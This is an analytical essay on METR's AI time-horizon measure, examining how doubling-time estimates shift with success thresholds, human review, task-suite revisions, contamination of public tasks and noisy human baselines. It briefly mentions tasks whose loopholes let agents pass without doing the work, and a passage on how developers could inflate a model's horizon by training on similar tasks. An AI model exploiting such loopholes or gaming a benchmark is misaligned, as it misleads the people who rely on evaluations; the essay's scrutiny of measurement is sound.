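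The 50% and 80% horizons follow similar trends, so METR expects horizons at higher thresholds to do the same. But a given change in the slope of the success curve shifts the 99% horizon by 3.3 times as many doublings as the 80% horizon. A drift in slope too small to notice between 50% and 80% could therefore have a large effect at 99%. This makes the published doubling times a poor guide for work that is worth automating only if the agent almost never fails.

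### When people judge the work

Changing the scoring method can matter as much as changing the required success rate. METR scores its tasks automatically, and a program can pass the tests without being good enough to use.

METR (2026) measured the difference on SWE-bench Verified. Four programmers who maintain three of the benchmark's software projects reviewed 296 repairs for 95 problems, written by five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. They decided whether they would accept each repair into the project, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it.

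To see how strict the reviewers were, METR also gave them 47 human-written repairs that the projects had already accepted. The reviewers approved 68% of those. METR divided the AI models' approval rates by 0.68, so that a model whose repairs were approved as often as the human ones would score 100%. After this adjustment, the models still scored 24 percentage points lower with the reviewers than with the automatic tests. Roughly half of the AI repairs that passed the tests would not have been accepted into the project. Some were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke other parts of the program or failed to solve the problem.

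METR doesn't treat this as a fixed limit on what the models can do. The models had one attempt each and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would normally revise the work after a review. Better instructions might also fix many of the style faults.

The effect on horizons depends on how the rejection rate varies with task length, which can't be determined from an overall approval rate. Human review might lower the odds of success by the same factor at every length. A fall from 70% to 46%, for instance, divides the odds by 2.7. With a slope of 0.7, every horizon would then be about a quarter as long, and the doubling time wouldn't change. But if reviewers rejected 30% of passing solutions even on the shortest tasks, an agent's success rate could never exceed 70%, and it would have no 80% horizon.

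The doubling time would change if the gap between tests and reviewers grew or shrank as models improved. METR found that the automatic scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than the reviewers' scores, with a standard error of 5.5, but considers this only weak evidence that progress is slower when reviewers judge the work. Among models that were the best at their release, the difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, and in one of the three projects the reviewers' scores rose faster.

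Comparing gains in percentage points can also mislead. Doubling the odds of success raises a score from 50% to 67%, a gain of 17 points, but from 25% to 40%, a gain of 15. The reviewers' scores started lower, so they could gain fewer points a year even if the odds improved at the same pace under both rules.

Human judges have sometimes rejected all of the models' output on more open-ended work. As part of METR's November 2026 update, models had to design new tests of AI for METR's researchers to use. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. A success rate of zero gives no horizon or doubling time, so METR's graph can't show whether progress on such work is fast or slow.

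Companies can apply a more practical rule and count a piece of real work as a success if an agent finishes it without human help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) studies how its own researchers use coding agents. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that these agents finished 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. Naam's comparison implies that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success is about 12 minutes. If the two figures describe similar agents, success on this work falls very gradually as tasks get longer, and the 50% horizon is more than ten times the 80% one. When the curve is that flat, even a small change in its slope changes the 80% horizon a lot. The slow growth that Naam found in OpenAI's 80% horizon between June and October 2026 could therefore have happened alongside much faster growth at 50%.

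## Does the doubling time survive a change in the mix of tasks?

A change to a task suite can alter how long the tasks take people or the kind of work they involve. Changing only the lengths shouldn't affect horizons much, because METR's curve predicts a success rate for each length. Adding 10-hour tasks, for example, would mainly make the curve more accurate around 10 hours. A horizon moves when the new tasks are harder or easier for the agent than old tasks of the same length.

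The doubling time would stay the same if the new tasks were harder by the same factor for every agent, but it would get shorter if they suited recent agents better than older ones.

How much steeper depends on the period. Suppose horizons double every d months, and a new suite favours newer agents by a steadily growing margin. After T months, it has raised the newest agent's horizon by a factor r relative to the oldest agent's. The doubling time becomes

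T/(T/d + log₂ r)

If a change in the task suite doubles the newest agent's time horizon relative to the oldest agent's, a seven-month doubling time falls only to 6.4 months for a trend covering 80 months, but to 5.4 months for one covering two years and 4.4 months for one covering a single year. A trend fitted only to recent models is therefore much more sensitive to the choice of tasks than one that goes back to 2019.

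### From TH1.0 to TH1.1

METR came close to running this experiment in January 2026, when it replaced TH1.0 with TH1.1. It added 73 tasks from HCAST, removed 15 and revised 53. Most of the tasks it removed or revised had confusing instructions, scoring errors or loopholes that let an agent pass without doing the work. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

METR then estimated new horizons for 14 of the 33 models it had tested on TH1.0, and the results for seven show a clear pattern.

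| Agent | TH1.0 | TH1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| o3 (April 2025) | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 86 minutes | 101 minutes | +18% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
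| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

Both versions of GPT-4 have shorter horizons on the new suite, and all five models from 2025 have longer ones. The change did not multiply every horizon by the same factor, so it affected the doubling time.

| Models released | Doubling time on TH1.0 | Doubling time on TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
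| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The difference between the doubling times since 2023 is large enough to matter for forecasts. Horizons that double every 165 days grow 4.6-fold in a year, while those that double every 131 days grow 6.9-fold. After two years, the faster trend gives horizons more than twice as long.

The trend since 2019 looks stable partly because METR did not retest the oldest models. It kept the TH1.0 horizons of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and joined them to the new results, so the start of the line couldn't move. The horizons of models from 2023 fell and those of models from 2025 rose, which bent the line but hardly changed its average slope. METR notes that a straight line fits slightly less well than before. The unchanged doubling time of 196 days is therefore weak evidence that the doubling time doesn't depend on the tasks.

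TH1.1's 131-day estimate falls just inside TH1.0's 95% interval for the same period, 129 to 211 days, and even that is a lenient test. The two trends use slightly different sets of models, with 17 frontier models on TH1.0 and 11 on TH1.1, which may account for some of the difference.

### Was it the tasks or the software?

At the same time, METR also switched the software that runs its agents from Vivaria, which it developed itself, to Inspect, an open-source program from the UK AI Security Institute. This software gives the agent its tools and manages each attempt, so it can affect how well the agent does.

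METR tested three models on both suites with both programs, which makes it possible to look at the tasks separately.

| Agent | Vivaria, old to new tasks | Inspect, old to new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.2 to 6 minutes | 6.0 to 5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 56 to 56 minutes | 59 to 57 minutes |
| o3 (April 2025) | 94 to 116 minutes | 78 to 119 minutes |

With either program, the new tasks shortened the oldest model's horizon, barely changed the middle model's and lengthened the newest model's. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with Vivaria on the old tasks, but on the new tasks the two programs gave nearly the same horizons. METR ran the March 2023 version of GPT-4 only with Vivaria, so a change of software can't have caused the 35% fall in its horizon.

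Three models are too few to measure the effect precisely, and chance differences between attempts also contribute. But the results support METR's explanation that the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. METR had no strict rule for choosing the new tasks. It added HCAST tasks that had since passed its quality checks, and it considers the new suite enough of an improvement to justify a small change in what the horizon measures.

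This change in the mix was mild, since the new tasks came from an existing collection by the same organisation and covered the same kinds of work. It still shortened the doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth.

### How much can a few tasks matter?

*How to game the METR plot*, which objected that TH1.0 has only 14 tasks between one and four hours, also examines Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results. The model completed about 60% of the tasks that take people one to two hours, yet its horizon was 59 minutes because it failed all six tasks between two and four hours, which pulled the curve down. Most of those six were cybersecurity contests in which the agent has to break into a system to find hidden text. The essay suggests that Anthropic may have held back on training in this area because of the potential for misuse.

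If so, six tasks from one field strongly influenced the horizon of the best model of early 2025. But when METR enlarged the suite, the model's horizon rose only from 56 minutes to 60, so the original estimate doesn't seem to have been very inaccurate.

A few tasks can make a large difference to an agent's measured horizon. If a suite's tasks are spread evenly over 17 doublings of human time, each doubling of the horizon raises the agent's average score by about 1/17, or six percentage points. A reader commenting below the essay puts the average scores of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 at 70% and 75%. That five-point difference, equivalent to eight or nine of TH1.0's 170 tasks, corresponds to a doubling of the horizon, from 138 minutes to 289.

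A developer could therefore double a model's horizon by teaching it to complete eight or nine more tasks. HCAST's published documentation describes what each task is about, and the essay argues that a company could buy or generate training data for similar tasks. Companies have good commercial reasons to train models on programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, the fields METR tests, and the essay doesn't accuse any of them of trying to raise its position on the graph. Training in those fields could still make the horizon grow faster than AI's ability in fields that get less attention.

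The essay also argues that the exponential trend follows almost automatically from METR's logistic curve. Its author calculated horizons from the models' overall scores alone, with the same slope of 0.7 for every model, and still got an exponential trend. A METR researcher replied that other curves give the same result, including a straight line they had fitted as a quick check. The researcher attributed the trend to the roughly even spread of task lengths on a log scale and the roughly steady rise in the models' scores.

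The second fact is informative, since scores could have stalled. But the scores are on METR's tasks, so the reply doesn't address the objection about training. The essay's author later accepted that the choice of curve mattered less than the overlap between METR's topics and the companies' priorities.

### Public and private tasks

Training can distort the results more directly if it includes the test tasks themselves. About 15% of the tasks in TH1.1 are public, with both instructions and solutions: one of the 66 SWAA tasks, 28 of the 157 HCAST tasks and all five RE-Bench tasks. Each public task comes with a request not to train on it.

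In March 2026, METR recalculated its horizons using only the private tasks. Most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 5 to 10%, some up and some down. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Almost all of this came from RE-Bench, the set of machine learning research problems. Claude Opus 4.6 did far better on four of the five problems than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released less than three months earlier.

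| Public RE-Bench task | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Training a small chat model by reinforcement learning | 0% | 100% |
| Solving programming contest problems in Rust with a language model | 25% | 100% |
| Predicting results at larger scale from small experiments | 25% | 86% |
| Repairing a model's damaged embedding layer | 50% | 100% |

Anthropic told METR it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR ran simple checks and found no sign that the model had memorised them. Claude Opus 4.6 also does unusually well on other tasks where the agent has to improve a measurable result, such as a program's speed. METR therefore thinks the scores are legitimate and that the drop shows how strongly a few tasks can affect a horizon.

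The effect on the doubling time is smaller. The horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which is 7.7 doublings in 35 months, or one every 4.5 months. Using the private-only horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 gives 6.9 doublings, or one every five months. This calculation leaves GPT-4's horizon unchanged, which is reasonable because other models' private-only horizons differed so little from their full ones. The doubling time from a line fitted to all the models would change even less.

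From Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6, though, the horizon more than doubled with the public tasks included and grew by roughly a third to a half without them.

The comparison can reveal whether a model has seen particular solutions, but not whether developers trained it on similar tasks, because that would raise scores on public and private tasks alike. To detect such training, METR would need tasks of a kind that developers hadn't anticipated.

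### The ceiling of TH1.1

METR wrote in its February 2026 progress report that TH1.1, the suite it had introduced only a month before, was nearly saturated, meaning that the best agents could already complete most of its tasks. In May, when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the graph, METR also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

TH1.1 has no tasks over 30 hours, so a horizon of 16 hours is less than one doubling below that limit. With a slope of 0.7, an agent with that horizon should complete 39% of 30-hour tasks. The suite therefore has no tasks so long that the agent would almost always fail them.

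The 31 longest tasks are also too few to distinguish between strong agents. Suppose they all took people about 15 hours. An agent with a 16-hour horizon would complete about 16 of them, and one with a 32-hour horizon about 20. But if agents either always or never succeed at a given task, as they often do, the number could easily vary by three depending on which tasks METR happened to include. Doubling the horizon would then change the number of completed tasks by barely more than the noise. Shorter tasks add some information, but only if the curve has the right shape.

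Adding long tasks does reduce the uncertainty in horizon estimates. The upper end of the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times its estimated horizon on TH1.0, and 2.3 times on TH1.1, which has twice as many long tasks. But for Claude Opus 4.6, the upper end was more than five times the estimate, by Cotra's figures.

The ceiling makes the end of the trend line depend heavily on a few results, though it doesn't bias the doubling time in a known direction. People use those same results to judge whether progress has sped up. METR could fix this problem only by adding much longer tasks. Having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours, more than all the human attempts in the original study took.

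### TH2 and the November 2026 update

METR's next suite, TH2, includes tasks much longer than the longest in the old suite. According to Newsroom America, the update also added more open-ended tasks, and the human completion times for the longer tasks are estimates.

Kinniment and colleagues got their 27-hour horizon from the new tasks with checkable answers. Twenty-seven hours is close to the length of the longest task in TH1.1. Their doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, lies between TH1.1's estimates of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

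The harder tasks therefore didn't reveal a slowdown that the old suite had hidden, which is good evidence that the fast recent growth wasn't an artefact of a saturated suite. If recent models had done well on TH1.1 mainly because they had learned its particular kinds of task, their horizons should have grown much more slowly on new, longer tasks.

This comparison is less controlled than the one between TH1.0 and TH1.1, however, because the set of models changed along with the tasks. The new tasks are also still mostly software work, a field that AI companies concentrate on.

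Kinniment and colleagues found another limit besides task length. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled people who attempted them. To extend the graph, METR needs tasks that some people can complete but the best agents often can't, and such tasks are becoming harder to find in these fields.

### Tasks that need judgment

The update also included work that a program can't easily score. Models had to design tests of AI, none of which METR's staff found useful, and rate philosophical arguments. Newsroom America reports that the models did worse than people.

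METR had already begun to use a wider range of tasks before the update. When METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September, it used five tasks chosen to show how much the model might speed up AI research. One was a restricted version of a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible, which has an objective result. Another, drawn from a dataset of conceptual arguments that people had rated for quality, tested whether the model's judgment agreed with theirs.

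Models are also improving on hard-to-score tasks, according to Kinniment and colleagues. But a rating of an argument can't be converted into a success rate at a given task length, so there is no doubling time to compare with the 3.6 months.

Suppose such tasks made up a fifth of METR's suite at every task length, and all agents failed them. An agent would then need to complete 62.5% of the other tasks to reach 50% overall. With a slope of 0.7, every horizon would be about half as long, and the doubling time wouldn't change.

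If agents gradually learned to do these tasks, the doubling time would become shorter. Suppose agents at first fail 40% of all tasks for lack of judgment, and a year later only 20%. Their horizon on the mixed suite would rise from a tenth of their horizon on the ordinary tasks to about half of it, which adds 2.3 doublings to the growth on the ordinary tasks. If the horizon on those tasks doubles every four months, the horizon on the mixed suite would double every 2.3 months. Weaker results on judgment tasks therefore mean that a broader suite would show much shorter horizons, or none at all if agents failed more than half the tasks at every length, but not necessarily slower growth.

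METR scored tasks for messiness and found that progress was about as fast on the messier ones as on the cleaner ones. This is some evidence that the doubling time would survive a change in the mix of tasks, but none of those tasks was as open-ended as designing a useful test.

### Why verifiable work might improve faster

Time horizons could plausibly grow at different rates on different kinds of task because of how models are trained. Developers partly use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This works best where a computer can check each answer, as in programming and mathematics. It's harder to apply when success is vaguely defined or takes a long time to confirm, as with the choice of a new research direction.

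Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on work whose results are harder to check. Epoch found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test of unusual machine learning problems that it ran without external tools. But a change of pace would have been hard to detect there, because the data included only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

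METR's tasks are verifiable because its method needs automatic scoring. Naam argues that this need biases AI benchmarks in general towards clear-cut tasks and away from messy real work, even within computer science. The slow growth Naam found in OpenAI's internal horizon over four months fits this argument.

Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long criticised how researchers evaluate AI, welcomed METR's more creative tests. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that the weak results on open-ended tasks were unsurprising and that a fuller understanding would take much more work.

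### Other kinds of work

In a 2025 study of how horizons vary across domains, METR found that the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more on science questions, mathematics contests and programming problems, and that these horizons were doubling every two to six months. METR's own suite was therefore fairly typical of this group in both horizon length and recent growth.

Horizons for visual computer use, in which an agent operates ordinary programs by looking at the screen and clicking, were 40 to 100 times shorter but were growing at a similar rate. Here, changing the tasks acts like changing the unit. If agents' horizons double every four months, a field whose horizons are 64 times shorter is six doublings, or two years, behind. Applying METR's horizons directly to office software would badly overestimate what agents could do at a given time, but would get the pace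 of improvement about right.

Self-driving cars were an exception. Their horizon, based on how far Tesla's system could drive before a person had to intervene, grew by only about 0.6 doublings a year, or one doubling every 20 months. Driving differs from METR's tasks in almost every respect, so this result has little bearing on software, but it does show that a doubling time of a few months isn't a general property of AI.

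Doubling times can also differ between software benchmarks. The original study repeated its method on SWE-bench Verified, the cleaned-up set of repairs to open-source programs, and got a doubling time of less than three months, compared with seven months on METR's suite. However, the SWE-bench trend covered only recent models, whose horizons were also growing faster on METR's tasks. The human times differed too, because those for SWE-bench were rough estimates for an engineer who already knew the project. Such estimates may be especially low for the easiest repairs, which would make weak models' horizons too short and the growth from weak to strong models look too fast.

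A flatter success curve can also give one field a shorter doubling time than another, even if AI is not improving faster there. The survey of workplace tasks by Mertens and colleagues is an example.

METR summarizes the evidence as showing similar exponential trends in other domains, but at different levels. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. The trends are similar, but only loosely. Over one year, a two-month doubling time produces 64-fold growth, while a six-month doubling time produces fourfold growth.

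### Without written reasoning

The conditions of a test can matter as much as its tasks. Today's models usually write out their reasoning before they answer, which lets them store intermediate results and notice mistakes. Feedbagel's *METR Research Shows Frontier AI Task-Completion Capabilities Doubling Every Few Months* summarises a study that estimated how long a task models could complete without any written reasoning.

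Horizons measured without written reasoning have grown much more slowly, doubling only about once a year. At that pace, a horizon quadruples in two years, whereas one that doubles every 3.6 months grows about a hundredfold. The contrast suggests that much of the recent growth in ordinary horizons comes from models making better use of written reasoning, and less from improvement in what they can do without it. This doesn't make METR's doubling time wrong, since people who use agents let them reason in writing. But it shows that AI horizons have no single growth rate, even for one set of models.

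### Which tasks should a suite represent?

All these comparisons are harder to interpret because there is no correct mix of tasks. A poll can be wrong about a country's voters because there is a definite list of voters to sample from, but METR has no such list of tasks. It has described its principles for selecting tasks in several places, and after the change to TH1.1 it acknowledged that it needs to define more clearly which tasks it wants to measure.

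The problem gets worse as horizons get longer. In a January note on the method's limits, METR (2026) warns that different reasonable ways of extending the suite could produce quite different trends. For example, all of the suite's tasks are self-contained, while most work that takes people months involves collaboration. Someone who builds a six-month task has to decide whether the agent should deal with colleagues, ask a manager for feedback or work alone from written instructions.

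According to the note, a three-year horizon could mean that an AI can replace a person on a three-year project with the usual guidance from a manager, or that it can do the whole job independently. Tasks built around each meaning would test a different ability, and agents might be improving at the two abilities at different rates. METR's existing tasks can't distinguish between them, so we can't tell from the doubling time up to 27 hours which one the trend would reach first.

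## Does the doubling time survive a change in the human baselines?

Time horizons are based on how long people take to complete tasks, so a task's place on METR's scale depends on whom METR timed, how much they already knew and how METR treated failed attempts. Different choices would have changed the doubling time only if they had multiplied the times for long and short tasks by different factors.

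### Where the human times come from

Most of METR's baseliners attended one of the world's top 100 universities, and the software engineers among them have more experience than the machine learning and cybersecurity specialists. For HCAST, Kwa and colleagues had the baseliners work in the same software environment as the agents and recorded their screens and voices so that reviewers could spot cheating. Baseliners earned bonuses for completing a task and for being faster than others who attempted it.

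METR employees provided the times for the single-step SWAA tasks. METR's normal setup adds a few seconds to tens of seconds to every attempt, which is far too much for a task that takes two seconds, so the employees used a web page whose clock started after the general instructions and stopped as soon as they answered. They made three or four attempts at each task.

A typical task in TH1.1 has about four human attempts, according to Nguyen and Fithian. Some tasks have no usable timing because nobody attempted them or too few people succeeded. For these tasks, a METR researcher estimates the time, sometimes with an expert's help, using evidence such as how long similar tasks took and how long people needed when testing the task before its release.

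These estimates make up 29% of the human times in TH1.1 and are concentrated among the longest tasks. METR has measured times for only five of the 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, so 84% of the times for those tasks are estimates, compared with about 20% for shorter tasks. The strongest agents complete nearly all the short tasks, so their horizons depend heavily on the long tasks, which have the least reliable times.

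### Newcomers and maintainers

The small jobs from METR's code repository also show how much prior knowledge matters. For four of them, Kwa and colleagues had times from both a maintainer and a contractor new to the code. Maintainers scored the contractors' work from 0 to 1. A score of 0.75 means the work was acceptable despite trivial faults, and 0.25 means it needed small changes first.

| Job | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Contractor's score |
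|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing a plotting step | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 16 | 1 |
| One part of a two-part request | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 14 | 1 |
| Writing comments in ten files | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 19 | 0.75 |
| Changing how a bootstrap weights its data | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 6 | 0.25 |

The contractors often didn't know the tools or statistical methods that the project used, while the AI models knew these but had trouble with the wider context of the code. Even so, the models' success rates were roughly what METR's curves predict when task length is measured by the contractors' times, and well below what they predict when it is measured by the maintainers' times. Kwa and colleagues conclude that a horizon probably corresponds better to a newcomer's labour than to that of someone who knows the project well.

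METR warns that its human times are probably longer than an expert would need in their day-to-day job. However, METR's baseliners are probably more skilled than the average software engineer, which would make the times shorter. The baseliners may still be slower than the best engineers at AI companies.

If contractors always took ten times as long as maintainers, switching between them would change only the unit, not the doubling time. But the four jobs suggest that the ratio falls as jobs get longer. From the five-minute jobs to the 20-minute one, maintainers' time doubled twice, while contractors' time rose from an average of 80 minutes to 113, or half a doubling. If that pattern held more widely, horizons in maintainer minutes would double about four times as fast as horizons in contractor minutes over this range.

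A single 20-minute job, which the contractor didn't quite finish, can't establish a ratio like that. But the direction makes sense, because someone new to a codebase has to learn much the same things about it however small the repair is. METR designs its tasks to need little context, so the effect should be smaller in its suite than in these jobs.

### Errors that change the doubling time

If the human times are all off by the same factor, the doubling time doesn't change. Random errors largely cancel, except near the ends of the range of task lengths. An error factor that grows with task length is more serious because it changes the doubling time.

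Suppose the recorded times are right for the shortest tasks and twice the true value for the longest, and that the error grows evenly with each doubling in between. If horizons really grow by D doublings across this range, they will seem to grow by D + 1, so

measured doubling time = true doubling time × D/(D + 1)

A twofold error would make a true doubling time of 4.0 months look like 3.6 months over the range from one minute to eight hours, which is 8.9 doublings. The same error has a larger effect over a shorter range. From one hour to eight hours is only three doublings, so a true doubling time of 4.8 months would look like 3.6.

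If the recorded times for the longest tasks are instead half the true values, D + 1 becomes D − 1. The table shows the true doubling time in each case for a measured doubling time of 3.6 months.

| True range of horizons | Doublings | Longest times twice too long | Longest times half the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds to 8 hours | 13.8 | 3.9 months | 3.3 months |
| 1 minute to 8 hours | 8.9 | 4.0 months | 3.2 months |
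| 1 hour to 8 hours | 3 | 4.8 months | 2.4 months |

Even an error in the human baselines that grows with task length would have little effect on the doubling time since 2019, because task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000. Kwa makes this argument in a January 2026 note for METR.

Claims about recent acceleration are much more vulnerable to errors in the human times. Suppose horizons double steadily every 4.8 months, and that human times are accurate up to one hour but drift to twice the true value by eight hours. The measured doubling time would be 4.8 months until the horizon reached an hour, and 3.6 months after that. Progress would seem to have sped up by a third even though its true rate had not changed. Tom Cunningham, a colleague of Kwa's, raised this problem in relation to growth in 2025. Most of the longer tasks have no human baselines, so a consistent error in estimating their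 times could lead METR to misjudge how much growth sped up that year.

The same applies to the 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues reported. If TH2's estimated times for long tasks were twice the true times, only 3.75 of the 4.75 doublings between March 2025 and November 2026 would be real, and a measured doubling time of 3.6 months over that period should be 4.6 months. If the estimates were half the true times, it should be 3.0 months. Growth would be fast either way, but 4.6 months is close to the pace that METR had already measured for models released since 2023, while 3.0 months would be a clear acceleration.

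### A length-dependent error in practice

Kwa and colleagues found an error of this kind in their own analysis of SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark's annotators had only sorted its repairs into time bands, such as "under 15 minutes" or "one to four hours", so the researchers gave each band a single time. They then had contractors do six of the repairs to check these times.

Four repairs from the "under 15 minutes" band took the contractors 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The geometric mean is 33 minutes, more than eight times the 3.9 minutes assumed in the analysis. Two repairs from the "one to four hours" band averaged 132 minutes, close to the assumed 120. The assumed times were therefore far too short for easy repairs but about right for hard ones, which makes growth look too fast.

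Between the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and o1, the horizon doubled 2.2 times on METR's tasks, from 8.6 to 39 minutes, and 5.4 times on SWE-bench Verified, from 1.2 to 51 minutes.

The contractors' times allow a rough correction. Between the two bands they tested, the assumed time rises by 4.9 doublings but the contractors' time by only two. Each doubling of assumed time therefore corresponds to about 0.4 doublings of contractor time, which reduces the 5.4 doublings on SWE-bench to 2.2, the same as on METR's tasks. This close a match must be partly luck, because it rests on only six repairs. But the error in human times is large enough to explain the whole difference between SWE-bench and METR's tasks in growth from one model to the other.

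### How noisy are the human times?

People who succeed at the same task can take very different times to do it. In a note for METR, Barry compared successful attempts at the same tasks and estimated that 80% of single attempts are within a factor of about three of the task's true length. On Barry's figures, averaging four successful attempts would reduce that factor to about 1.6.

Estimates of how long tasks take humans are less reliable than measured times. For the tasks that had both an advance estimate and successful human attempts, about 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the measured time. Most of the longest tasks have only an estimate.

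Noise like this distorts the top of the range even if estimates are as often too low as too high. Suppose all the long tasks in a suite really take eight hours, but METR has recorded some as four hours and others as 16. The longest recorded times are then all too high. An agent that completes half of the long tasks will complete about half of those recorded as 16 hours, so its success rate will seem to fall more slowly with task length than it really does, and its estimated 50% horizon may be too long. Barry expects noise to have this effect on the strongest agents. Noise also tends to shorten 80% horizons, because when METR records a long task as short, an agent's failures on it lower the agent's success rate among supposedly short tasks, where it should be high.

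Barry estimated the size of the effect in two ways. One was to cap every human time at eight hours, which reduced recent models' 50% horizons by 10 to 15%. Some of these horizons were still above eight hours with the cap, so a few tasks with wildly overestimated human times can't be the reason they are so long.

The other method, called SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation), makes the noise worse on purpose to learn what it does. Barry added random errors of several sizes to the human times, made 200 altered datasets for each size, and calculated the horizons again. Barry then fitted the formula

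horizon with added noise = original horizon × e^(bλ)

where λ compares the variance of the added noise with the variance of the noise already in the data. At λ = 1 the added noise is as large as the existing noise. Setting λ to −1 extends the trend backwards to what the horizon would have been without any noise.

For Claude Opus 4.6, this correction reduced the 50% horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes and raised the 80% horizon by 9%, to 1 hour 16 minutes. With a common slope for all agents, the noise made little difference, and the corrected 50% horizon was 7 hours 51 minutes. With the Weibull curve, the corrected 50% horizon was 6 hours 49 minutes. The correction thus removed much of the disagreement between Barry's alternative curves, which suggests that some of it arose because the same noise in the times affected each curve differently.

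The correction is very uncertain because it extends a trend into a region with no data. When Barry added as much noise as the data already contain, the 95% range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from no change to an increase of 150%. Barry couldn't rule out a true reduction anywhere between zero and 60%.

Removing the noise would lengthen the doubling time, because it would lower only the end of the trend line. Noise made no substantial difference to the 50% horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5. Between the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, for example, the doubling time would rise from 4.5 months to 5.0. It would change less for a line fitted to all the models, but could change more for one fitted to only the latest few.

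### Averages and failed attempts

METR also has to combine several people's times into one. Kwa writes that using the ordinary average instead of the geometric mean would raise the combined times by about 25%. Barry found no clear sign that the noise between people varies across tasks, so this would be close to a change of unit, with every task's time multiplied by about the same factor.

It wouldn't be exactly one, though. Times for the longest tasks would rise least, because the two averages are identical when a task has only one successful attempt, and estimated times wouldn't change. But even if times for the shortest tasks rose by 25% and those for the longest didn't rise, a doubling time of 3.6 months between one minute and eight hours would increase only to 3.7 months. In their original study, Kwa and colleagues also tried replacing the average with each task's fastest time, and then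 with its slowest, on tasks with at least two attempts, and found their results largely robust to such changes.

Failed attempts are harder to deal with. METR leaves them out, so a task's human time is based only on the people who completed it. If half of all baseliners can finish a task in two hours, and the other half would need eight but give up after three, METR would record two hours, although the geometric mean of the times everyone would need is four.

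This shortens the times of long tasks most, because people fail them more often. On many of the longer tasks, fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. Kwa and colleagues are therefore less confident in these times and think they may be too short. If they are, METR has been underestimating the pace of AI progress.

METR left out the failed human attempts partly because people often failed for reasons that don't apply to AI, such as boredom, an interruption or a lack of expertise in the field. METR's payments also encouraged people to guess quickly or give up so that they could move on to tasks where they expected to earn more. A failure after three hours may therefore be weak evidence of how long the task takes. METR could use survival analysis to treat it as evidence that the task takes more than three hours, but this would be wrong if the person had just lost interest.

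In the reanalysis of 29 November 2026, ErnestScribbler tested how the failures affect the results. Accounting for them raised horizons by 28 to 47%. Doubling times changed by less than 10%, as in the rest of the reanalysis.

The two results are consistent, because a 47% increase is just over half a doubling. Even if the increase applied in full to the newest models and not at all to the oldest, the doubling time as horizons grow from one minute to eight hours would shorten by only about 6%. From one hour to eight hours it would shorten by about 16%, so a small change in the long-run doubling time doesn't guarantee a small change in the recent one.

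ErnestScribbler also identified a possible bias but couldn't test for it with the available data, and has asked METR for the data needed. Stronger baseliners may have attempted the harder tasks, since METR tries to match people to tasks that suit them. If so, the recorded times for long tasks are shorter than the times the short-task baseliners would have needed, and horizons measured with one consistent group of people would grow faster than METR's.

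If the bias exists, it would make the measured doubling time too long, as leaving out failures does, while noise at the top of the range would make it too short. Nobody has yet estimated all three effects together, so it isn't clear whether better baselines would make recent progress look faster or slower.

### Should human success rates set the threshold?

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* compares agents with METR's human baseliners, who often failed the long tasks. It defines an agent's horizon as the longest task length at which the agent still succeeds more often than the baseliners.

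If an agent has a 50% horizon h and a slope β, and the baseliners as a group have a 50% horizon H and a slope γ, the curves cross at a task length t* given by

ln t* = (β·ln h − γ·ln H)/(β − γ)

Agents have usually had steeper curves than people, so they do better than people on tasks shorter than t* and worse on longer ones. When the two slopes are nearly equal, the denominator is close to zero, and a tiny change in either slope moves the crossing point a long way. In an example with invented slopes, people have a horizon of 1.5 hours and a slope of 0.6, and an agent has a horizon of five hours.

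| Agent's slope | Curves cross at | Success rate of both at that length |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 56 hours | 10% |
| 0.7 | 6,900 hours | 0.6% |
| 0.65 | 9.4 million hours | 0.008% |

This happened with Claude Opus 4.5. Its slope was so close to the baseliners' that its horizon on this definition was 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. If people with better incentives could do twice as well as METR's baseliners on the longest tasks, the horizon would be 35.9 minutes, which is lower by a factor of 12 billion.

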